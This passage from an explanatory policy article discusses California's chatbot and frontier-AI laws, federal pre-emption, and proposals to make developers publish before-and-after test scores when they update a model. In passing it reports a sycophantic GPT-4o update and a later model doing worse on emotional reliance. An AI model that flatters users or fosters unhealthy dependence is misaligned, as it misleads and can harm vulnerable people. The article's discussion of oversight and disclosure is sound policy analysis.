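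An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services, and it must publish the details. From July 2027, it must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it issued. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The law doesn't require an operator to test a new version before release or compare it with the old one. The referral count can't replace that comparison. If referrals rose from 100,000 to 150,000 after an update, the new model might be better at noticing danger, more users might be in crisis, or the model might be referring people who didn't need a hotline. The law also sets no measure for emotional reliance, on which GPT-5.1 did worse.

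### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and told federal regulators to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order can't repeal state laws itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

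Congress doesn't appear to have passed such an act by December 2026, so the table treats the state laws as valid. When Newsom signed SB 813 that September, McNerney's office quoted the senator as saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. The state laws' status could still change quickly, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models throughout the country. If so, a federal act that removed them would also end disclosure duties that now benefit people in other states.

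### The case for narrow duties

California's legislators had a political reason to keep SB 53 narrow, because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on frontier models, in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill and called its approach "very light-touch". A narrow law also has practical reasons behind it, since a full outside study of every model change would be very expensive and would overwhelm the few organisations able to do one.

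Delay can also hurt users. If the law had required a month of outside testing before any change, people would have kept using the sycophantic version of GPT-4o during that month. Publishing test conversations may also reveal trade secrets.

These are good arguments against requiring a full audit before every update, but not against making developers publish results they already have. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it already had the scores and knew how many conversations were in each test, so publishing those numbers would have taken almost no effort. A law could let developers return to an earlier version without new tests and release urgent fixes before they file a report. The Code already allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer submits an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Disclosure rules can also protect secrets, since SB 53 permits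 redactions if the developer explains them, and the Code lets officials read sample conversations that the public can't.

A harder objection is that compulsory publication might discourage testing. If a company had to publish every safety result, it could avoid an embarrassing score for emotional reliance by not testing for it. A law could require a minimum set of tests. Those tests might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but legislators would struggle to keep the set current. OpenAI replaced its own mental health test within six months. A regulator could revise the set each year and require developers to run the old and new tests side by side whenever a test is replaced.

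When a company replaces the default model in a chatbot with millions of users, a modest disclosure rule might give it 15 business days to publish both versions' scores on the required tests, the number of conversations in each test and any baseline it had dropped since its last report. OpenAI took 24 days to publish its October evidence, so the deadline would have made little difference. The required details would have mattered more, especially with GPT-5.2, when OpenAI dropped the October baseline from its main table.
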